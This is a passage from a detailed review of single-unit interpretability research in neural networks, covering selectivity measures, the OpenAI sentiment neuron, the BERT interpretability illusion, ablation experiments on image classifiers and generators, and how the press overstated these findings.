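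Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the highest-scoring pictures, which can look alike even for a random mixture of units. Pictures that score highest on the same mixture probably have similar patterns of activation, and such pictures tend to look alike. Bau and colleagues used a harder test, comparing all activations above a threshold with labels fixed in advance. So single units can match human concepts more closely than random mixtures do, even though the top pictures for a random mixture can also look alike.

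The rotation test counts distinct concepts, so if many rotated axes matched the same texture, the count would fall even though each axis was still interpretable. More importantly, the test compares single units with random directions, not with the best ones. In the three-unit sparse code, for example, a random direction would probably miss the combination that separates cats from everything else. The test therefore supports only a weak version of the basis claim, that units are better than arbitrary directions. A careful search might still find directions better than units.

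Units are plausibly special because the function f, which turns negative sums into zero, acts on each unit separately, so training does not treat all directions alike. But the alignment is not essential to good performance. Bau and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training. Its accuracy was about the same, at 50.5 percent instead of 50.0, but it had far fewer interpretable units. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate.

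### Hits and false alarms

Even if units are good axes to study, they may be poor detectors. Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity on thousands of hidden units in AlexNet. Their team included Bowers, who defends the idea of grandmother cells, so it had no general objection to selective units. The table shows results for the 2,239 units they analysed in one layer near the output.

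| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 top-activating pictures that belong to one category | Above 0.9 for 14 units |
| Mean selectivity | How far the average activation for one category exceeds the average for all others | Above 0.9 for 1,487 units |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a category that activates the unit more than any other picture does | 0.08 for the best unit |
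| Complete separation | Whether every picture in a category activates the unit more than any other picture does | No units |

By mean selectivity, two-thirds of the units look highly specialised. By the strictest measure, none are. The formula for mean selectivity helps explain the gap:

(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Here μ_A is the average activation for the category and μ_B the average for everything else. A score of 0.9 means that μ_A is 19 times μ_B. A unit can score high even if it responds to few pictures in the category, because many units are inactive for most pictures, which makes μ_B tiny. A unit that responds to one picture of a lamp and to nothing else, including other lamps, gets a perfect score of 1. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common category among the pictures that activated it most was orangutans.

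Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The best unit, another that responded to monarch butterflies, scored 0.91, so it must have detected at least 91 percent of the monarchs and responded to at most 9 percent of the other pictures. But because monarchs were so rare, nearly all the pictures above its threshold were again false alarms. The researchers put the share above 99 percent, although their other figures imply at most about 98 percent.

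They then examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in three versions of two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. All 49 units had a higher average activation for buses than for other things, so the labels had some basis. But even for the best unit, only 58 of the 100 top-activating pictures showed buses, and for the unit with the highest overlap score in one network, none did.

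This comparison is somewhat harsh. Only 0.3 percent of the pictures showed buses, so 58 out of 100 is nearly 200 times the rate expected by chance. ImageNet also gives each picture only one label, so a street scene with a bus may count as a false alarm because its label is "traffic light". Network Dissection also scores a unit on where in a picture it responds, which a test on whole pictures does not measure. Even so, a unit with no buses among its top 100 pictures is not a bus detector in any ordinary sense.

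Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology. They suggest that one reasonable standard is a threshold at which the unit's hits outnumber its misses and also outnumber its false alarms. They think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. This would also explain how a network of unreliable units can classify pictures well, because later layers can combine evidence from many of them.

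Some other networks do have units that separate a category perfectly. Bowers and colleagues had found them in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, when the networks had to remember several words at once. No such units appeared when the networks had to remember only a single word. This fits the argument that shared units become ambiguous when a network has to represent several things together, as with the cat and the face in the three-unit code. AlexNet has to name only one thing per picture. However, the recurrent networks were also very small, which could instead explain why they differed from AlexNet.

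### Three assumptions

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the problem goes beyond the choice of measure. They write that pictures of what a unit responds to are so appealing that they can create a feeling of understanding whether or not they are faithful. Morcos had studied single units himself and had earlier helped introduce the mean selectivity score. Leavitt and Morcos identify three assumptions that such pictures encourage.

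A picture of a unit's preferred input does not always represent how the unit behaves in general. The dog unit responded to flowers, and the butterfly unit did not respond to 72 monarchs. Leavitt and Morcos add an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. If a unit responds to random noise, a method that computes its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the unit.

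The scene network has 15 units that detect buildings, which casts doubt on another common assumption, that each unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tests this assumption directly by switching units off.

The remaining assumption is that the unit is typical of the network. In the layer where Zhou and colleagues found lamp units, 45 percent of the units did not detect objects. Researchers and journalists choose the clearest examples to print, so a reader who sees a lamp unit and a dog unit may think the whole network is made up of such units.

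Leavitt and Morcos recommend using pictures to form falsifiable hypotheses, then testing them quantitatively. The rotation test is a good example, since Bau and colleagues stated in advance what each hypothesis predicted. Leavitt and Morcos favour studying patterns across many units over the properties of single ones.

### Tests with people

They also complain that researchers seldom run controlled experiments to check whether visualisations help people understand a network. Gale's study included one of the first such checks, in which five or six volunteers judged the computed images for each unit. The output layer served as a control because each of its units has a known category.

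| Layer | Units for which at least 80% saw a common object | Of these, object matched the unit's top photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34% |
| First fully connected layer | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95% |

People failed to agree on an object for about 40 percent of the units even in the output layer, so the method misses many units that do represent something. But that can't explain why so few hidden units passed. When people did agree about a hidden unit, the object they named usually differed from the one in the photograph that activated it most. An image that is easy to interpret can therefore be a poor guide to the unit.

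These results, in which almost no units showed a recognisable object, seem to clash with those of Bau and colleagues, whose raters found 194 of 256 units interpretable in the corresponding layer of the scene network. Both findings can be true of similar layers, and much of the gap probably comes from what people were asked to judge. Bau's raters judged patches of real photographs and could accept a colour or texture as the answer, while Gale's volunteers judged artificial images and had to answer "no" unless they saw an object, animal or place. The networks had also learned different tasks.

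Since then, many researchers have turned from single units to directions, largely because units often respond to several unrelated things, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains. Researchers have also continued to describe units, with more attention to how to score the descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 18 scores is an example.

Developers also still build tools for watching units live, and now sometimes test them on users. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a program that shows beginners how activations and weights change while a small network learns. In a study with 31 participants, it received a higher usability score than six established tools, and over 70 percent said that it made training seem substantially more transparent. Those ratings measure how clear the network seemed to participants. Testing whether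 they understood it better would require asking them to predict how a unit responds to pictures they haven't seen.

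## The sentiment neuron

Stories about single units shifted from pictures to text in the middle of the decade. A network that reads text one character at a time has to carry information forward in its activations, so a unit can represent something about the whole passage so far, such as whether a quotation is still open. In April 2017 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced that a unit in one of its networks represented the sentiment of product reviews, meaning whether they were favourable or unfavourable. On its own, this unit was a much better classifier than Google's cat unit, and changing its value changed what the network wrote.

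### Quotation marks and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of a text. Some learned from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, others from the source code of the Linux operating system. The networks were recurrent, which means that they pass their activations from one step to the next. In the most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), each unit has a memory c, which changes with every character:

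c_new = f · c_old + i · g

The network computes f, i and g from the current character and its own previous state. The values of f and i lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. If f is 0 and both i and g are 1 at an opening quotation mark, the memory becomes 1. If f is then 1 and i is 0 for every character inside the quotation, the memory stays at 1. It returns to 0 when f drops to 0 at the closing mark.

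The researchers found units that behaved much like this. One was active inside quotations and worked over stretches of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could trace errors back over only 100. Another started each line at a high value, which fell with every character until the line ended. Some units responded to comments in code, and others responded more strongly the further a block of code was indented.

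The evidence consisted of passages coloured by a unit's activation. The researchers wrote that the units "robustly identify" such patterns, but they didn't count misses or false alarms. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) argues that it is hard to draw definite or quantitative conclusions from individual units this way, and that the method becomes less useful as networks grow.

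In a 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of the units had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large share did nothing he could interpret. He called some of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network's state is "largely distributed". But he also wrote that the network "decided" that quotations were worth tracking, which is the same kind of language as saying that a network "looked for cats".

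### One unit out of 4,096

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) tested whether a network that only predicts the next character would learn something useful about the meaning of a text. They chose sentiment as the test, so they trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or about 38 billion characters. The network was an LSTM variant with a single layer of 4,096 units, and training took about a month on four graphics processors.

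The network had no output for sentiment, so the researchers added a classifier. They ran the network over a labelled review, took the final values of all 4,096 units, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and computed

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆))

They used labelled reviews to set the weights w and the constant b, without changing the network. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, compared with the previous best of 90.2 percent.

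Radford and colleagues noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that one unit's weight stood out. They tested this unit on full-length film reviews from IMDB, where its final values formed two humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The researchers took the small difference to suggest that the unit's value holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment.

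The result is much stronger than the cat unit's. Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so giving the same answer every time would be right 50 percent of the time. The sentiment unit made about 85 percent fewer errors than that, whereas the cat unit made 28 percent fewer errors than always answering "no". If the values for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, their centres are about 2.9 standard deviations apart for sentiment and 1.2 for cats. The sentiment unit also did slightly better than a strong conventional program listed in the paper, which learned from labelled reviews and scored 91.87 percent. The best system at the time reached 94.09 percent.

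### Fixing the unit's value

Radford and colleagues also had the network write text while they held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 at every step. To generate text, a program picks a next character according to the network's predicted probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats. The network produced reviews such as one beginning "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1, and complaints about broken products and wasted money with the unit at −1.

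This experiment shows that the later steps of the network use the sentiment unit's value in a way that fits the label "sentiment". The unit is therefore unlike the lamp in Thomas and French's food machine, which always showed the right colour but had no effect on the meal. Nobody reported a similar experiment for the cat unit.

The evidence has gaps. The paper includes about five samples for each setting and gives no count of how many came out as intended. The researchers note that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and one printed example begins "Great little item." They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They don't report what happened when they fixed other units, so a reader can't tell whether this was the only unit that could change the tone. Forcing a unit to an extreme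 value shows that it can influence the text, but not that the network depends on it.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" also reports other limits. On a large collection of Yelp reviews, the full set of units reached 95.22 percent accuracy, slightly below the 95.64 percent of a simple classifier that counted short sequences of words. The paper suggests that the network concentrated on the last few sentences of long reviews. It leaves open the question of why sentiment ended up in one unit. One possible reason is that sentiment helps to predict what comes next in a review. Another is that the formula for the network's memory treats each unit separately, which may lead the network to align what it stores with single units.

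### The announcement and the coverage

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) made bolder claims about the unit than the paper did. It described a "distinct 'sentiment neuron' which contains almost all of the sentiment signal", although its text gave no accuracy for the unit alone. It said predicting characters had "resulted in discovering the concept of sentiment" and called the unit a "direct dial" for the tone of generated text. But it acknowledged that the results were weaker for long documents and for text unlike reviews, and that the underlying phenomena remained "more mysterious than clear".

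The phrase "discovering the concept" resembles Jeff Dean's remark that Google's network had invented the concept of a cat. The claim is better supported here, because the unit separated positive from negative reviews well and affected the text the network generated. However, the researchers had chosen sentiment in advance and used labelled reviews to find the unit.

Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* reported that the system had "developed into an unsupervised system" and that it trained itself by classifying reviews as positive or negative. Both statements are wrong, because the training was unsupervised from the start and the network never classified reviews during it. The researchers used a separate classifier for that, with labels. Futurism quoted the remark that the phenomena were mysterious but left out the two limits.

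Other outlets went further. Fanatical Futurist's *An AI backed by Elon Musk just ‘evolved’ to learn by itself* (2017) made the word "Magic" its own paragraph and said that even the researchers couldn't explain the result. The article also said that unsupervised learning removes the need for "huge tomes of training data", though it mentioned the 82 million reviews used to train the model. TechTheLead's *Unsupervised AI Trains Itself How To Analyze Sentiment* used the hashtag "#machinemagic".

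One reader, Chada, was fascinated by the result but pointed out in the blog post *Sentiment Neuron* that Karpathy's group had found interpretable units before, which these stories had not mentioned. Radford and colleagues had themselves described their unit as a scaled-up example of what Karpathy's group had seen.

### Leaving the unit out

If one unit holds almost all the sentiment signal, a classifier should do badly without it. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), using OpenAI's published weights. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone. They split the data differently from OpenAI, so their figures differ slightly.

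| Units the classifier could use | Film-review sentences (Stanford) | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving the sentiment unit out lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On IMDB, the other 4,095 units together did slightly better than the sentiment unit alone. Radford and colleagues had inferred from a small gap that almost all the information was in one unit, but by the same reasoning, almost all of it is also in the others.

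Of the four tests in the table, IMDB was the most favourable for the single unit, which came within a percentage point of the full set of units. On the three tests with shorter texts, it fell about 3 points behind, making between a quarter and two-fifths more errors.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on each unit separately and found that some other single units rivalled the sentiment unit, though many were poor predictors. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of these groups beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences. When they removed units in order of classifier weight, highest first, accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment unit alone until only about 100 of the 4,096 units were left.

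So the network keeps sentiment information in more than one place. One unit represents sentiment very clearly, and many others carry enough of the same information to replace it. Of the five claims, those about the unit's selectivity and its ability to detect sentiment in reviews are consistent with the test, but the claim that no other unit does its job is not.

Donnelly and Roegiest somewhat overstate their case when they say that the unit can reduce accuracy. Their evidence is a rise from 91.76 to 91.87 percent on the Stanford sentences, a difference of about two sentences. It is also not surprising that 100 units together can beat one.

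More importantly, they removed the unit only from the classifier's input. The unit could still pass its value to other units while the network processed text, so some of the information about sentiment in those units may have come from it. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the one in which OpenAI fixed the unit's value. To find out how much the network depends on the unit, researchers would have to hold it at zero while the network processes text and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. Neither paper reports this test.

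### How a penalty can single out one unit

The L1 penalty helps explain how a unit can look unique when it isn't. The classifier minimises

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two units carry exactly the same signal s, but unit 1 has the value s and unit 2 has the value 0.8s. To make good predictions, the classifier needs to recover s, so it needs w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. The table compares three ways of doing this.

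| Choice of weights | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of sizes (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only unit 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Both units | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.61 |

All three make identical predictions. The L1 penalty is lowest when unit 2 has a weight of zero, although unit 2 contains the same information as unit 1. Another common penalty, L2, adds up the squares of the weights and is lowest when the weight is split between the two units. Someone who looked only at the weights would find one sentiment unit with L1 and two with L2.

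The same thing happens when many units each carry a signal weakly. If each of 100 units has the value 0.1s, the classifier needs weights that add up to 10 to recover s, so the L1 penalty is ten times as high as for unit 1. Such a group of units could predict sentiment well and still get no weight.

Radford and colleagues used the L1 penalty because it worked better when they had few labelled examples. The penalty didn't produce the unit's 92.30 percent accuracy, which they measured separately with a simple threshold. But a unit with a zero weight may still contain information about sentiment, because the zero means only that the classifier could do without that unit, given the others.

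When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network, they again found a single unit with a large weight, but its sign was reversed, so that high values went with negative reviews. Nvidia had found the same reversal in its own copy. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of later language models, and that intervening on this direction affects their behaviour. Like OpenAI's sentiment neuron, the direction is a single scale from negative to positive, but it can combine many units.

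### "Wonderful" and "Terrible"

Radford and colleagues described the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of "local sentiment", although its name suggests that it represents the sentiment of a whole review. OpenAI noted that words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted its value sharply.

Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much the end of a text matters by adding one word to every test example. Adding "Wonderful" to the Stanford sentences lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, about what it would score by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 percent. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to between 50 and 53 percent.

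The problem came largely from using only the network's final state. When the researchers averaged each unit's values over the whole text, accuracy on the Stanford sentences was lower without an added word, at 88.03 percent, but stayed near 89 percent with either word added. The high scores had depended on test reviews that ended in the usual way. These tests used all the units, so they don't show how much of the error was due to the sentiment unit.

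### One unit, three meanings

Research on single units in language models grew into a field, which *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) surveys. Much of this research relied on the examples that most strongly activate a unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading these examples can be.

BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each unit in its last layer. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The sentences that most activated unit 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns alone would have been enough to label the unit confidently. On Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs.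 In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To see how common this was, the researchers collected sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top examples for a single unit, some held those for a random direction, and some held random sentences. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern, such as a shared topic or sentence structure. The judges knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random.

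| Ten sentences | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But they usually changed with the dataset, and each unit averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as units. Szegedy and colleagues had claimed this for image networks from a few rows of pictures. Here the evidence was counts and a blind comparison, though the sample was small.

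Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where similar sentences lie close together. The ten points furthest out in any direction will often be neighbours, and therefore have something in common, even if the direction itself has no meaning. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space, so a different group of neighbours is furthest out in each. A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many units, including a Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric that did so for 56. Removing such outliers did not eliminate the illusion. The judges may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some judges found them far more readily than others.

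The researchers did find evidence that some units have meaning. They divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of the combinations of unit and word, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed the pattern in all four datasets, but this is still far more than chance would produce. Some directions therefore keep a meaning across datasets, but looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

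They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. The sentiment unit passes a limited version of this test. Its accuracy was between 84 and 92 percent on all four of Donnelly and Roegiest's datasets, counting every review rather than only the ten that activate it most. But all four datasets consist of reviews, and two draw on the same collection of film reviews. Nobody in these studies tested whether the unit also tracks sentiment in news reports or private letters.

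Some units may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units that help a model predict one particular next word are likely to behave consistently in different contexts. The top examples for the units it studies came from at least two of the many kinds of text in its dataset. The paper notes that a unit could still mislead if its highest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

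## Experiments that removed or suppressed selective units

A unit may respond strongly to cats even if the network can recognise cats without it. Le and colleagues did not test this by switching off Google's cat unit, and Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from a classifier's input. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, tested image classifiers more directly. They switched off units one at a time and checked whether losing the selective ones harmed performance more than losing the others.

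### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used the mean selectivity score on which most of AlexNet's units looked highly specialised. This score is the difference between a unit's average activation for its strongest class and its average for all the others, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has a score of 0.6/1.0, or 0.6.

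Because the index uses only averages, it doesn't show how often a unit responds strongly to pictures without cats. Suppose the test set has 100 pictures of cats, all with an activation of 0.8, and 900 other pictures. If the others all have an activation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 separates the cats perfectly. But if 225 of the others have an activation of 0.8 and the rest have 0, their average is still 0.2, and the index is 0.6 in both cases. Any threshold low enough to include the cats then also includes those 225 pictures, so fewer than a third of the pictures that pass it are cats.

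The index can also be low for a unit that detects something perfectly, if that thing is not one of the classes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. If a unit has an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle, its highest class average is 1 and its average over the other nine classes is 5/9, so it scores only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels, and that their results might not apply to selectivity for features.

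### Switching off one unit at a time

The team tested a simple network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. To remove a unit, they held its activation at zero for every picture and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then measured how much worse the network's predictions became on pictures not used in training.

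They then calculated the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it. The correlation is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. On MNIST it was 0.095, close to zero, and removing a highly selective unit often did hardly any damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, too, the selective units were no more important than the others.

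Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units "may actually be harmful" to a network. The correlation doesn't establish this. It shows that removing a more selective unit reduced performance less, whereas removing a harmful unit would improve performance. Their other evidence was that batch normalisation, which often improves networks, also made units less selective. This is suggestive, but batch normalisation also changes many other things.

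In the same experiments, the team trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. As the team removed more units, the performance of these networks fell faster than that of networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on a few units therefore seems to go with poor performance on new pictures, though in these tests the team removed units in random order, regardless of how selective they were.

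### DeepMind's announcement and the press

Morcos and Barrett (2018) connected the result to the famous cases in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post on DeepMind's website. They wrote that researchers had emphasized "cat neurons, sentiment neurons, and parentheses neurons" and, in neuroscience, Jennifer Aniston neurons. They concluded that "'cat neurons' were no more important than confusing neurons", their term for units that respond to a seemingly random mix of pictures.

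The post is more careful than the paper in not suggesting that selective units are harmful. But it leaves out the warning about features, and it describes a cat neuron as one that is active only for cats. Few units in such networks would meet that description, and the experiments ranked units on a scale of averages. DeepMind also had no results for the sentiment unit or the Aniston cell, and such results were hard to get for any brain cell. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, explain that silencing a single neuron in a brain is technically difficult, although new methods of controlling cells with light may change that.

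News reports of the finding were less excited than those about the original cat neuron, but they also contained mistakes. The BBC's *DeepMind explores inner workings of AI* said neurons with no preference for cats "play as big a role in the learning process" as cat neurons. The researchers had removed units only after the networks finished learning, so the experiment couldn't show what role the units played in learning. SiliconANGLE's *New DeepMind research applies ‘neuron deletion’ to improve AI models* (2018) presented the work as a way to find faults in networks and didn't mention the result about cat neurons.

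Two years later, KDnuggets' *Learning by Forgetting* (2020) said that specialised neurons were commonly thought to be more relevant than others, and that DeepMind had "proved exactly the opposite". The opposite would be that specialised neurons matter less, but the article later reports, correctly, that they were "no more important". Tests on three kinds of image classifier also can't prove a general rule about neural networks.

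### Damage that an average hides

Bolei Zhou, who had found the lamp units in 2014, soon replied with three colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but thought overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

The main example was a unit that responded to beds, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

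Overall accuracy changes little when the network gets worse at recognising one kind of place, because the test set covered 365 kinds, with 200 pictures of each. Even if the network lost all ability to recognise one kind, overall accuracy could fall by no more than 1/365, or 0.27 points. A drop of 0.2 points is about 146 of the 73,000 pictures, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for about 76 of those 146.

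For more than half the units in the layer with the bed unit, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. For each class, the researchers also removed units one after another, always choosing the one whose loss lowered that class's accuracy most. On average, removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

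The reply also reports a comparison of single units with random directions, using the same kind of random rotation as in the Network Dissection study. Setting one of the rotated axes to zero did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a unit did. So single units also matter more to particular decisions than random directions do, though this test, too, did not compare them with the best directions.

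Zhou and colleagues reported a clear relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage its removal did to the worst-hit class. In their own review, Barrett and colleagues put that correlation at only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, and many were unimportant. Zhou's group also used measures such as a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which of the 365 classes its removal would damage most. Their predictions were correct for only 39 percent of units, though this was far better than chance.

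The two sides therefore disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Removing a unit labeled "bed" will probably make the network worse on bedrooms, but a high selectivity score does not guarantee that removing a unit will have any effect.

### Units that can replace each other

A unit may also seem unimportant because other units do the same job, as with the sentiment unit. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also describe the reverse case. Suppose a picture belongs to class A when exactly one of two units is active, and to class B when both or neither are. Neither unit alone provides any information about the class, but together they determine it. A score that rates each unit separately would overrate redundant units and miss the importance of this pair.

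To account for redundancy, the researchers ranked the units, removed them in order, and measured how accuracy changed. They used small networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs. In one 500-unit layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 100 of the best units were enough for full accuracy, yet the researchers had to remove about 250 of the best before the network could no longer classify pictures. Because of this redundancy, removing any one of those units alone would have made that unit look useless.

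When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a network together, they got much the same result as DeepMind. When they ranked each layer separately, the result reversed, and removing the more selective or informative units generally did more damage. The reversal can happen because later layers have more selective units but also more redundancy. The invented figures below show how.

| Unit | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
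|---|---|---|
| Early layer, unit 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Early layer, unit 2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Late layer, unit 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late layer, unit 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

In each layer, disabling the more selective unit does more damage. But across all four units, selectivity and damage have a rank correlation of −0.6. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the late units are more selective and easier to replace.

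The paradox can't fully explain DeepMind's result, because Morcos and colleagues had also analysed each layer separately. They found that most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and that selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later ones. Part of the disagreement may come from batch normalisation, which DeepMind normally used in its convolutional networks. Amjad and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in networks trained with it.

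In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) looked for units that could replace others. They computed an image that strongly activated a given unit, then counted how many other units in the layer responded to it even more strongly. In a small CIFAR-10 network, more selective units had more of these possible replacements, which would explain why the network could work without them. On ImageNet, the researchers found no such relationship. They also inferred that one unit could replace another from its stronger activation for the same image, which doesn't show that it would have the same effect on later layers.

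Not all units are replaceable. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some for none.

### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed removal experiments in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a version of VGG-16 that recognised 365 kinds of scene, and measured how much accuracy fell for each kind. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

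The researchers then removed units in groups. They measured how accurately the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, on a test where guessing would be right half the time, and how accurately it could choose among all 365 scene categories.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
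| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were thus necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts in this network, and the same was true of other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The team chose the units on training pictures and tested them on new ones, so luck in the selection can't explain the result.

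This is good evidence that the network uses its tree and snow units, but not that it has a ski resort neuron, since recognising a ski resort took a group of units and each unit helped to recognise several scenes. The units that matched human concepts best were those that mattered to many classes. A snow unit that helps with ski resorts, glaciers and igloos would have a lower class selectivity than one that helps with ski resorts alone, which is another reason DeepMind's index was a poor guide to importance.

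Bau and colleagues also studied networks that generate pictures. In these networks, units activate before the picture exists, so a tree unit can't be detecting a tree, but it may help produce one. In a network trained on photographs of churches, the team switched off the 20 units that matched trees best. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. Other objects stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of a building.

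The researchers also forced 20 door units to a high activation. On a building, this added a door in a size and style that suited the building. The same activations in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activity around it, and the label "door unit" doesn't convey this.

Neither experiment found a unit solely responsible for an object. Removing the 20 units left nearly half of the tree area. In a network that generated kitchens, one unit's activation predicted whether a picture would have a large window 78.2 percent of the time, but the network also drew large windows when that unit was inactive.

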